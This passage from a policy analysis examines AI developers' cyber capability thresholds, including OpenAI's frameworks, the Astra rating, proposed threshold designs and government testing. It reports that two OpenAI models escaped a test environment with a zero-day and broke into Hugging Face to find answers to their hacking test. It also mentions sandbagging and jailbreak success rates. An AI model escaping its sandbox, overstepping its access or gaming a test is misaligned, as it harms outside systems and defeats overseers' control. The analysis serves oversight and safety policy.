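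California's SB 53 made the dispute a legal one, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and the state's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* identifies itself, rather than the Preparedness Framework, as the document the law requires, so OpenAI may be able to violate the Preparedness Framework without breaking the law.

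The High level ensured that OpenAI built safeguards against misuse by outsiders, but OpenAI decided whether they were good enough. The safeguards included filters and identity checks for people who often used the model for risky work. OpenAI's own red team found six jailbreaks that reliably defeated one of the filters. The UK AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to build a jailbreak that worked on 78% of a set of forbidden requests, given up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI still judged the risk low enough for release, partly because it expected to detect people who got through.

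### Did the Hugging Face models reach Critical?

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that a pair of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just come out, and the other was a stronger model that OpenAI had not released. They had used a zero-day to reach the internet and were looking for the answers to the hacking test they were taking.

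Several critics interviewed for *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) thought that at least one of the models had reached Critical. Calvin said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had met the criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework would put the models at Critical. OpenAI did not answer the question directly, but promised a technical report after a review.

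Johnston also saw how OpenAI could disagree, since the part of the Critical threshold about zero-day exploits requires them to be "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough. Johnston suggested that OpenAI might want to see a model take control of the core of an operating system, for example.

But a model can also reach Critical if, given only a general goal, it devises and carries out a new kind of attack on a hardened target. That route doesn't depend on severity levels, so it fits the break-in better. Someone would still have to decide whether the attack was novel and whether Hugging Face was a hardened target. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

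OpenAI gave a partial answer in August, when it said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. It did not name the other model, which Fortune (2026) reports it has since deactivated. OpenAI later called Astra the first model it had designated as Critical, so it evidently never gave the unnamed model that rating. It has not explained why the unnamed model's part in the attack did not warrant a Critical rating.

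The break-in also weakened OpenAI's February defence, which relied on a lack of long-range autonomy, because the models had reportedly worked by themselves for days. Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. The break-in does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier, but OpenAI could no longer use that defence for its newest models.

### Astra and the promise to halt

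On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached this conclusion the night before, based on its own tests and the views of experts. Astra had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It required more isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. It planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were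 in place.

This was not a complete stop, which the framework may have required. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a model that reached Critical until it had specified safeguards and security standards suited to that level. On 7 August it had said only that it could not rule out Critical, so it could argue that the duty did not yet apply. But in February it had treated the same uncertainty as enough for a High rating.

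OpenAI could also argue that it had met the condition for continuing, because the framework requires it only to have specified the standards, not to have put every safeguard in place. OpenAI described stricter controls on the day of its announcement and paused the work that did not yet meet them. Outsiders cannot judge whether those controls amounted to a Critical standard, because OpenAI had left that standard to be written later. It was setting the requirements for a dangerous model after building it, although one purpose of a framework is to settle them beforehand.

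The threshold does seem to have hindered OpenAI's work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned run and a significant share of its work on Astra were still on hold. The company estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work.

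It is unclear how much of this was due to the threshold. OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, and later described the two-week pause as following the attack. Fortune (2026) also linked the pause to the attack and noted how expensive such safeguards can be. OpenAI might have paused some training after the attack even without a cyber threshold. The extra monitoring of Astra is better evidence that the threshold mattered, because OpenAI introduced that monitoring when it decided the model might be Critical.

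On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack on the computer running it. Astra had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. That is close to the kind of evidence Johnston had thought OpenAI might demand.

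OpenAI seems to have read its own threshold cautiously in this case. The framework refers to exploits of all severity levels in many critical systems, while OpenAI's published examples came from a browser, its components and an operating system, so OpenAI could have asked for more evidence before calling the model Critical. But it was equally free to take a stricter view of the evidence from Hugging Face, and outsiders cannot tell whether it applied the same reading to both sets of evidence.

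OpenAI had restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the rating. It also concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and further filters backed up those refusals. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time when its normal safeguards were off, and Astra never tried to.

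OpenAI planned to give the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first, and then to more defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient while it was still carrying out a new round of red teaming. It promised to publish more of its test results at launch, but until then outsiders had to take its judgement largely on trust.

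## Can a workable cyber threshold be written?

Critics of missing, vague or abandoned cyber thresholds assume that developers could have written better ones. Developers reply that it is unusually hard to set a threshold for hacking, and much of that reply is right. The difficulty explains why nobody has a threshold that reliably measures harm, but it is a weaker reason for having no threshold, because outside researchers have proposed one that a company can test before release and outsiders can largely check.

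### Why developers find it hard

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report on cyber risk makes the fullest case that a workable threshold is hard to write. One difficulty is that attackers and defenders need the same skills, so a test of how well a model finds flaws does not show which of them will benefit. This dual use also complicates safeguards. A filter often cannot separate legitimate requests from harmful ones without information about who is asking and whose system they want to test, and people can fake their credentials.

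The baseline also changes as maintainers patch old flaws, new ones appear, and rare tools become common. A level of ability that looks alarming when a company writes its framework may be ordinary by the time a model reaches it.

A company must also decide what to compare its model with. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two options. A fixed historical baseline is consistent, but it could hold back a careful company while its competitors carry on. A baseline that moves with the market avoids this but allows "risk creep", in which each model adds little risk over the one before, but the total keeps growing. If five releases in a row each raised successful attacks by 10%, together they would raise them by 61%.

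Harm also depends on the attacker and the target. A model that makes an amateur competent may be of little use to a state's hackers. A small gain for thousands of amateurs could do more damage than a large gain for one expert team, and the Forum says how to weigh the two is an open question. Its members' frameworks mostly ignore expert attackers. Several refer to "hardened" or well-protected targets, but the industry has not agreed on what counts as good protection.

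Finally, test scores are a poor guide to how much damage a model could do. Developers give their models different tools during tests, which makes the results hard to compare, and good scores soon become uninformative. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said his company's AI agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He thought the field was "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Armadin sells AI security testing, so Slater has an interest in saying this, but the Forum also lists the link between scores and risk as an unsolved problem.

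These difficulties are most serious for a threshold defined by harm. A company can avoid many of them by promising safeguards if a model can do a specific task, even if nobody knows how much damage would follow. This approach will sometimes restrict a model that would have helped defenders more than attackers, but a company can reduce that drawback by giving defenders access first.

### What the Forum's members agree on

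The Frontier Model Forum treats non-expert uplift and fully autonomous attack, two concerns that recur in its members' frameworks, as core thresholds on which the members are converging. A model crosses the first if it meaningfully reduces the skill, money or time that novices need. A model that crossed the second would free attackers from the limits of human operators' skill and working hours, and let them attack many targets at once.

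The Forum suggests five tasks that could indicate whether a model is near either threshold: planning an attack, finding a zero-day, writing complex malware, gaining greater control inside a network, and attacking a hardened target alone. Testers would check whether the model does these tasks significantly better than other available resources.

The agreement is weaker than it sounds, because no company clearly sets out both thresholds in the Forum's own table of members' wording. OpenAI's two levels describe what a model can do. Amazon's threshold is about helping a moderately skilled person, and Google DeepMind's does not mention the attacker's skill. Microsoft has the most detailed scale, with four levels. At the lowest, a model can answer questions about security threats but cannot meaningfully plan an attack. At the highest, it helps novices exploit major vulnerabilities or helps experts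 devise new strategies against hardened targets. But the upper levels depend on "meaningful uplift", which Microsoft leaves to judgement.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that a few developers have set numerical thresholds. The coding start-up Magic set its threshold at a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert attacker to find zero-days or break critical infrastructure. One of Meta's scenarios concerns flaws that expert teams would take a month or more to find. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework suggested a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks, but OpenAI later dropped this for reasons that are not publicly known. Developers can evidently write numerical thresholds, but it is harder to measure whether a model has crossed one, because the company would have to compare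 the cost or speed of an attack with and without the model.

### Estimating risk with a Bayesian network

Jackson and colleagues, at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, think developers should estimate the probability of harm instead of looking for a single level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous. They argue that current thresholds focus too much on spectacular new attacks and too little on common ones that AI could make cheaper. They also complain that developers rarely say whether they are assessing a model's use by a novice or an expert.

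The method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of factors linked by arrows. Each factor has several possible states, with probabilities that add up to 1. An arrow from one factor to another means that the first changes the probabilities of the second. Researchers break an attack into factors and fill in the probabilities from model tests, incident records and expert opinion. Where data is scarce, they can treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a sample of data, using a larger sample for a more confident expert. Real data can then gradually outweigh the estimate.

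Jackson and colleagues use the example of phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal information or get into a system. The simplified version below combines three figures they cite from an earlier experiment with three invented ones.

| Factor | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients who click on a personalised AI-written email | 54% | Experiment |
| Recipients who click on an ordinary phishing email | 12% | Experiment |
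| Phishing emails that a strong AI filter catches | 97.25% | Experiment |
| Phishing emails that an ordinary filter catches | 70% | Invented |
| Employers with the strong filter | 40% | Invented |
| Phishing emails written with AI | 30% | Invented |

Assume that each filter catches AI-written and ordinary emails equally well. The probability that a phishing email gets past the filter is:

(0.4 × 0.0275) + (0.6 × 0.30) = 0.191

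The probability that someone clicks on an email that gets through is:

(0.3 × 0.54) + (0.7 × 0.12) = 0.246

Multiplying the two gives 0.047, or about 47 clicks for every 1,000 emails sent. If a new model makes AI-written phishing so easy that its share rises from 30% to 80%, the number of clicks rises to 87. If the share of employers with the strong filter also rises to 80%, the number falls to 37, lower than before the new model came out. The network can also work backwards. In the original case, learning that someone clicked raises the probability that AI wrote the email from 30% to 66%.

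A company that set its limit at 50 clicks per 1,000 would need safeguards in the second case but not in the third, so the method does take account of defenders. But the result depends heavily on the invented figures. If ordinary filters caught 85% of phishing emails instead of 70%, the new model would lead to only 46 clicks with those filters alone, and the company could release it.

The example also leaves out volume. If attackers sent four times as many emails, the third case would produce about 150 clicks instead of 37. According to industry figures that Jackson and colleagues cite, phishing attacks roughly quadrupled between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025, though the figures do not measure how much of the increase was due to AI.

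The uplift a company measures also depends on what it compares its model with. In the experiment, AI-written emails did about as well as those written by human experts, so a comparison with experts would show almost no uplift. But people who received the AI-written emails were more than four times as likely to click as people who received ordinary phishing emails.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks is scarce and that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell their products. Someone would also have to keep the network up to date. Even a perfect network could not show how much risk is acceptable, which they regard as a decision for society.

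A larger attempt, led by SaferAI, shows how uncertain the estimates still are. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses networks to model nine kinds of attack. For each, the researchers estimated the number of attackers, how often each would try, how likely an attempt was to succeed and how much damage a success would cause. They linked these estimates to models' scores on two hacking benchmarks.

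Nine security experts made estimates for one of the attacks, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the probability of success. They also disagreed more about the effects of models that could solve harder benchmark tasks, which are the models a threshold most needs to identify. For the other attacks, the researchers used language models instead of human experts. Existing AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine cases, but Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. For now, such networks are better for finding out what experts disagree about than for deciding whether to release a model.

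### A common minimum threshold

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a threshold that is much easier to apply. Every company would run its model several times on the same simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. If the model completed the attack in any run, the company would have to strengthen its safeguards. The proposal would fix in advance the number of runs, the software around the model and the computing budget, which would be 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes). Companies could still set stricter thresholds, and the proposal would add higher levels for more dangerous abilities.

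They chose the line between no successes and some because it is harder to dispute than a threshold such as a 5% success rate. It also matches a real change in what models could do. The first models in their table to complete an attack were released in April 2026.

| Model | Released | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0 of 10 |
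| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 6 of 10 |

The proposal contains a statistical mistake. Anterola and colleagues do not want one lucky run to decide the result, so they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But they chose a Clopper–Pearson interval, whose lower end is above zero after a single success, however many runs there are, so one lucky run would still be enough. They could fix this by requiring the lower end to be above 5%, for example. At the usual 95% confidence level, Mythos Preview would cross that line but GPT-5.5 would not.

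Ten runs can also miss a dangerous model. A model that succeeds once in every twenty attempts has a 60% chance of failing all ten. With fifty runs, the chance of missing it falls to about 8%. A limited computing budget creates a similar problem, because models kept improving up to the largest budget tested. A model might fail within the official budget but succeed for an attacker willing to spend more.

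The threshold would also have been less cautious than OpenAI, which treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for hacking in February although the model never completed this attack. That is acceptable for a minimum threshold, as long as companies do not treat it as the only level that matters.

Anterola and colleagues also tried to estimate the harm in dollars. For each kind of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts by the probability of success and the damage per success, then compared the results with and without AI. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They calculated that to keep the added harm below $1 billion, attackers' effective access to a model like Mythos Preview could be no more than about 1.5% of what a public release would give them. This implies that a public release would add about $67 billion of harm a year.

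That figure is very uncertain. The authors chose many of the inputs themselves and describe the results as illustrative. They also compare a year's harm with a $1 billion figure in California law that applies to a single incident. Their proposed threshold does not depend on the calculation, so a company could adopt it without accepting their damage estimate.

### Precursor abilities and safety cases

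In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, suggests testing for danger earlier. The paper proposes replacing broad capability levels with a standard list of precursor abilities, which are smaller skills a model must have before it can do something more dangerous. Standards bodies would write the list, perhaps building on an early version from the Frontier Model Forum, and each company would say which precursors trigger which safeguards.

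The company would also have to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. If a model had one of the listed abilities and the company could not make a convincing case, it would pause development or deployment.

Pistillo's worked example is about AI models that scheme against their developers. A cyber version might start with the Forum's five tasks, because testers can check one step, such as gaining greater control of a machine, more easily than a complete attack. They might also spot the danger sooner.

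The difficulty is that few hacking skills are strictly necessary. An attacker can get into a network with a stolen password, a phishing email or a software flaw. Anterola and colleagues express the chance of getting in by at least one of two routes as:

1 − (1 − chance by phishing) × (1 − chance by software flaw)

If, for illustration, each route had a 30% chance of working, the attacker would have a 51% chance of getting in. With a model that was useless at finding flaws, the attacker would still have a 30% chance through phishing. A list that treated finding flaws as a necessary precursor would miss that model. The list could instead name "getting into a network by any means", but that is close to the kind of broad ability Pistillo wanted to replace.

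Many early steps are also ordinary skills for people who run or test computer networks. If these skills triggered safeguards, nearly every capable model would be affected, and the safety case would have to separate the dangerous models from the rest. When Pistillo wrote, no frontier developer had published a safety case, and he acknowledged that existing safety cases were closer to best guesses than guarantees.

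Pistillo discusses the objection that standards take too long to write, since an international standard usually takes about three years. A list produced over three years could easily be out of date by the time it is finished. On the 32-step network, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 22 for the best models released in April 2026, though the newer models had a larger computing budget. Pistillo proposes starting with the parts that experts already agree on and letting industry groups publish an early version. That would be faster, but it would also give developers more influence over the thresholds they have to meet.

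### How much confidence a test result deserves

A model that fails a hacking test may still be able to hack. The tester may not have found the right prompt, an attacker might later add better tools or more training, or the model could be deliberately underperforming. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that developers' frameworks do not take these possibilities seriously enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of highly advanced AI, published the essay, but the views are the three writers' own.

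Collman and colleagues reviewed five frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025. They argue that a test shows the least a model can do, while developers often treat it as showing the most. Google DeepMind, for instance, described what it would do with models "reaching" a dangerous level. They point out that it could act only on models it had assessed as reaching that level, not on any its tests had missed.

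They want each company to publish estimates of the total risk it is creating, how reliable its safeguards are, how often its tests give false positives and false negatives, and how much risk it is willing to leave in place. Each company should also explain how it reached these numbers. A poorly understood risk should be given a wide range of uncertainty rather than left out. They make this point about Anthropic's decision not to include highly persuasive AI in its commitments, but it applies equally to hacking, where not knowing where to set a threshold does not mean the risk is small.

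One objection is that the numbers would be little better than guesses. Collman and colleagues reply that even a guess gives critics something specific to challenge. That is a good argument for publishing estimates, but a less convincing one for using them to decide when a company must stop, because the experts in Murray and colleagues' study disagreed widely and a company could choose experts likely to give it a low number.

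The authors also believe that AI research is very likely to lead to human extinction, but their argument about testing does not depend on this. Part of their criticism is out of date because OpenAI has since treated models as having crossed a cyber threshold when it could not rule that out. This approach addresses some of the uncertainty by requiring evidence that a model is below the threshold, but it doesn't show how much risk remains after the safeguards are in place.

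### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | Can a company measure it before release? | Does it allow for defensive benefit? | Could an outsider tell that a model had crossed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | Partly, since attackers' and defenders' behaviour must be estimated | Yes, in the calculation | Only if the company publishes the network and its data |
| Common minimum test | Yes | Not in the test, though the safeguards can favour defenders | Yes, with access to the model and the same test |
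| Precursors and safety cases | Yes for the abilities, less so for the safety case | Only in the safety case | Yes for the abilities, but the safety case needs expert review |
| Published risk estimates | Only as estimates | Yes, if the company includes benefits | An outsider could question the estimate but not confirm it |

The proposals that account best for defenders are the hardest for outsiders to check, because the benefit to defenders depends on who gets the model and how quickly they fix their systems. A company has to predict both before release. Anterola and colleagues make a similar point about safeguards. An outsider could repeat their hacking test, but would need the company's records to judge whether its identity checks and filters kept attackers out.

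A company could address this by using a simple test to decide when it must act, and considering defenders when deciding what to do. Heron, the imaginary model that took over a practice network in six runs out of ten, would clearly cross the common minimum if it did the same on the 32-step network. The company could then give Heron to hospitals and software maintainers first, and publish its reasons for thinking wider access would be safe. People might disagree with those reasons, but they would know the company owed them an explanation.

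Someone would still have to protect the test. If every detail is public, a company can train its model on the answers or tune it to score just below the threshold, but if the test is secret, outsiders have to trust whoever runs it. The US government has chosen secrecy for its own cyber test, which Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as a classified benchmarking process. IAPS, a think tank, noted that the order behind the test did not specify which factors would decide whether a model was covered, or how much the public would learn. A better compromise would be for an independent body to keep the test private but publish the pass mark, the computing budget and each model's result.

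## What have governments and their AI institutes said and required?

Governments have tested how well frontier models can hack, advised companies on how to write frameworks, and passed laws that require large developers to have them. But no government institute appears to have publicly judged whether a named developer set its cyber threshold at the right level. The institutes publish findings on what a model can do and leave readers to compare them with the developer's policy. European regulators can now examine the thresholds, though mostly in private.

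### Advice on writing a framework

Before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the UK government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described nine processes that such policies might include. The government offered them as promising ideas, since the technology and companies' practices were still changing.

*Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) summarises what companies, governments and researchers thought a framework should contain. It was written for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, after the Seoul commitments. The paper covers three areas: identifying and assessing risks, reducing them, and governance. It was intended as an overview and a starting point for discussion. Such an outline helps readers notice what a framework lacks, but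 someone still has to decide what level of hacking ability is unacceptable.

The International AI Safety Report, written by independent experts with advisers from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, is similarly general. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, counted at least 12 companies with frameworks, more than twice as many as a year before. They described frameworks as setting out measures that developers "intend to implement". In the foreword, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, wrote that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm. His comment concerns AI risk management as a whole and does not distinguish companies with excellent cyber thresholds from those with none.

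Some of the update's evidence bears on cyber thresholds, because a threshold's usefulness depends on the safeguards that come with it. Attackers who had ten attempts at a prompt injection (an input designed to get round a model's safeguards) still succeeded about half the time. Bengio and colleagues also noted that removing a dangerous ability can conflict with a company's commercial aims. They gave the example of coding, which is valuable to customers but also useful for hacking. A company can remove some weapons research from a model's training data without losing many customers, but it could hardly remove programming without losing many.

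The report and the private raters share evidence and some people, which partly explains any agreement between them about frameworks. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, who helped write its ratings, was in the update's writing group, and Stuart Russell, a panellist for the AI Safety Index, was a senior adviser. AISI staff served in the secretariat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites both SaferAI's study and METR's comparison of frameworks.

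### How fast hacking ability has grown

AISI has tested models since November 2023 and had studied more than 30 by December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of the hacking tasks that someone with less than a year's experience could do, and by late 2025 they completed about half. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which usually require more than ten years of experience.

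AISI measures the trend by the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete at a chosen success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. At a 50% success rate, that length rose from under 10 minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025. It doubled roughly every eight months, which AISI treated as an upper bound, so the true doubling time may have been shorter.

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, AISI reported that its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February, this time for a success rate of 80%. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

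The length of task a model can manage grows about 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and about 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. This difference matters to anyone writing a threshold that will stay in place until the next revision.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, shows how far off a forecast could be. AISI estimated that it would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks lasting 16 minutes. Suppose a developer had then set a threshold at tasks lasting eight hours, 30 times as long. That is 4.9 doublings away:

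- at eight months per doubling, about 39 months
- at 4.7 months per doubling, about 23 months

Within eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. The developer would have reached its threshold more than a year earlier than either forecast.

The comparison is rough. Six tasks is a very small sample, and AISI had timed human experts on only some of them, so the other task lengths are estimates. The tasks also test separate skills in self-contained setups. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, so the results understate what the newest models can do. AISI cautioned that none of this evidence shows when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

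### The tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Tests on whole networks are closer to what most cyber thresholds describe. AISI built "The Last Ones", a 32-step corporate network that it estimates would take a person about 20 hours to get through. Anterola and colleagues later proposed it as a common minimum test. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

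Mythos Preview failed on AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates the control systems of an industrial site. It got stuck in the ordinary office computing before reaching the industrial part, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

AISI later received a newer version of the same model, which took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, some of that improvement could be luck. But if a developer tests an early version of a model against a threshold, the result may not hold for the version it releases. A framework therefore needs to specify which version the company will test and when it must test again.

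AISI reported that GPT-5.5 took over The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, but Anterola and colleagues counted two. That one-run difference could determine whether a model crosses a threshold. For example, if the lower end of the confidence interval had to be above 5%, three successes in ten would pass because the lower end is 6.7%, but two would not because it is 2.5%.

AISI noted that its test networks have no active defenders and that nothing penalizes a model for actions that would set off an alarm. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them, but it could not say whether the model could do the same to well-defended networks.

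This limit is the main reason the results cannot show conclusively whether a model has crossed most companies' thresholds. OpenAI's High level refers to reasonably hardened targets, and Meta's first cyber outcome refers to a fully patched corporate network. A company with either threshold could accept all of AISI's findings and still argue that its model had not reached it. AISI plans to add defenders and live monitoring to its ranges, which would make that argument harder to sustain.

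Still, when an outside body with no product to sell finds that a model can take over a network unaided, a company is under pressure to explain why the result does not cross its cyber threshold or, if it has no threshold, why it doesn't need one. AISI did not ask for either explanation about Mythos Preview. Its advice was for organisations that such a model might attack, and mostly covered basic security, such as installing updates promptly and keeping good logs.

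AISI has also tested safeguards, and its 2025 report found vulnerabilities in every system examined, though some took much more work to exploit than others. For some kinds of harmful request, the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40. A framework's commitment to "sufficient" safeguards could describe either model's level of protection.

### Testing in the United States

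The US counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Secretary re-established it under its current name in June 2025. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) described CAISI's focus as supporting the spread and secure use of American AI, protecting it from adversaries, and tracking competition with China. NIST did not list grading American companies' safety policies as part of that focus.

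In May 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI would evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI for cyber risk before their release, and called this the government's most significant attempt yet to get ahead of security threats from powerful AI. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary programme for testing the hacking ability of advanced American models. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that this came weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into companies. The benchmarking is classified, so the public cannot use it to check a developer's threshold.

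Most of the evaluations CAISI publishes of named models cover models from Chinese companies. NIST's list of CAISI's work includes assessments of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. CAISI and UK AISI jointly evaluated Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026 and planned to let anyone download. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found that it was significantly worse at hacking than the most recent frontier models with strong cyber abilities. That finding makes it harder for a company to argue that its own model adds little marginal risk because attackers could download an equally good one.

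The White House has also asked companies for promises about their own management. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, write that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight. These commitments are closer to what SaferAI scores as governance than to a threshold for hacking.

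A more technical project, guidance for measuring uplift, could do more to improve thresholds. On 24 November 2026 the centre, which now calls itself CAISSI, asked for comments on a draft. The consultation, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), runs until 22 February 2027. If companies whose cyber thresholds depend on uplift, such as Google DeepMind and Amazon, adopted a common method, outsiders could compare their measurements, but someone would still have to choose how much uplift triggers safeguards.

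### What the law requires

Three laws now require large developers to write down how they manage severe risks, and all three include hacking in some form. None sets the level of hacking ability at which a company must act.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act, with a Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| Start | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
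| Cyber risk covered | Large-scale sophisticated attacks, including those by people using a model | Catastrophic attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight | Similar to California |
| Who chooses the threshold | The developer, with review by the EU's AI Office | The developer | The developer |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

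The EU's requirements are the most demanding. Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk. The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as one voluntary way to show compliance. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template, written for an imaginary developer, that shows what the Code means in practice. METR based it mainly on the Code and partly on SB 53, and warned that it might not fully comply with either. METR also wrote that it did not think the example would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

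Under the template, developers always assess four risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence covers models that make it significantly easier for newcomers to mount large, sophisticated attacks, or that significantly increase the harm attackers can do. Signatories therefore cannot leave cyber offence out on the grounds that the right threshold is unclear, as Anthropic did in its voluntary policy.

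For each risk, the developer defines tiers of capability and describes the safeguards that go with them. At least one tier must exceed what its current models can do. The developer also estimates when its models will reach the higher tiers, though AISI's changing figures show that such forecasts are difficult. It assesses each model throughout the model's life, which the European Commission counts from the start of the main training run, so it could not wait until after release to test a model's hacking ability.

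The Code leaves the definition of each tier to the developer, and METR offers a definition for a hacking tier. A model reaches that tier if it could carry out damaging attacks by itself at no greater cost than hiring human experts. In METR's test, the model must solve, at least half the time, offensive challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would need security strong enough to stop most attackers from stealing the model's weights. Before release, it would have to check the identity of people who wanted the advanced hacking abilities, monitor for criminal use, and make a "best-effort" attempt to refuse or filter harmful requests.

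METR, which helped to invent frontier AI frameworks, suggests much stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons than against hacking. For these weapons, it would require robust filters and thousands of hours of red teaming that fail to find a universal jailbreak.

Judging by AISI's results, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would both have crossed METR's cyber tier by May 2026, though METR wrote it only in August 2025. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks lasting eight hours or more every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed the token limit. A company using the tier would then have had to write another, under the rule that it must always have a higher tier. That rule is a sensible answer to developers who complain that cyber thresholds go out of date, because the company keeps the old threshold's safeguards while it works out the next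 level.

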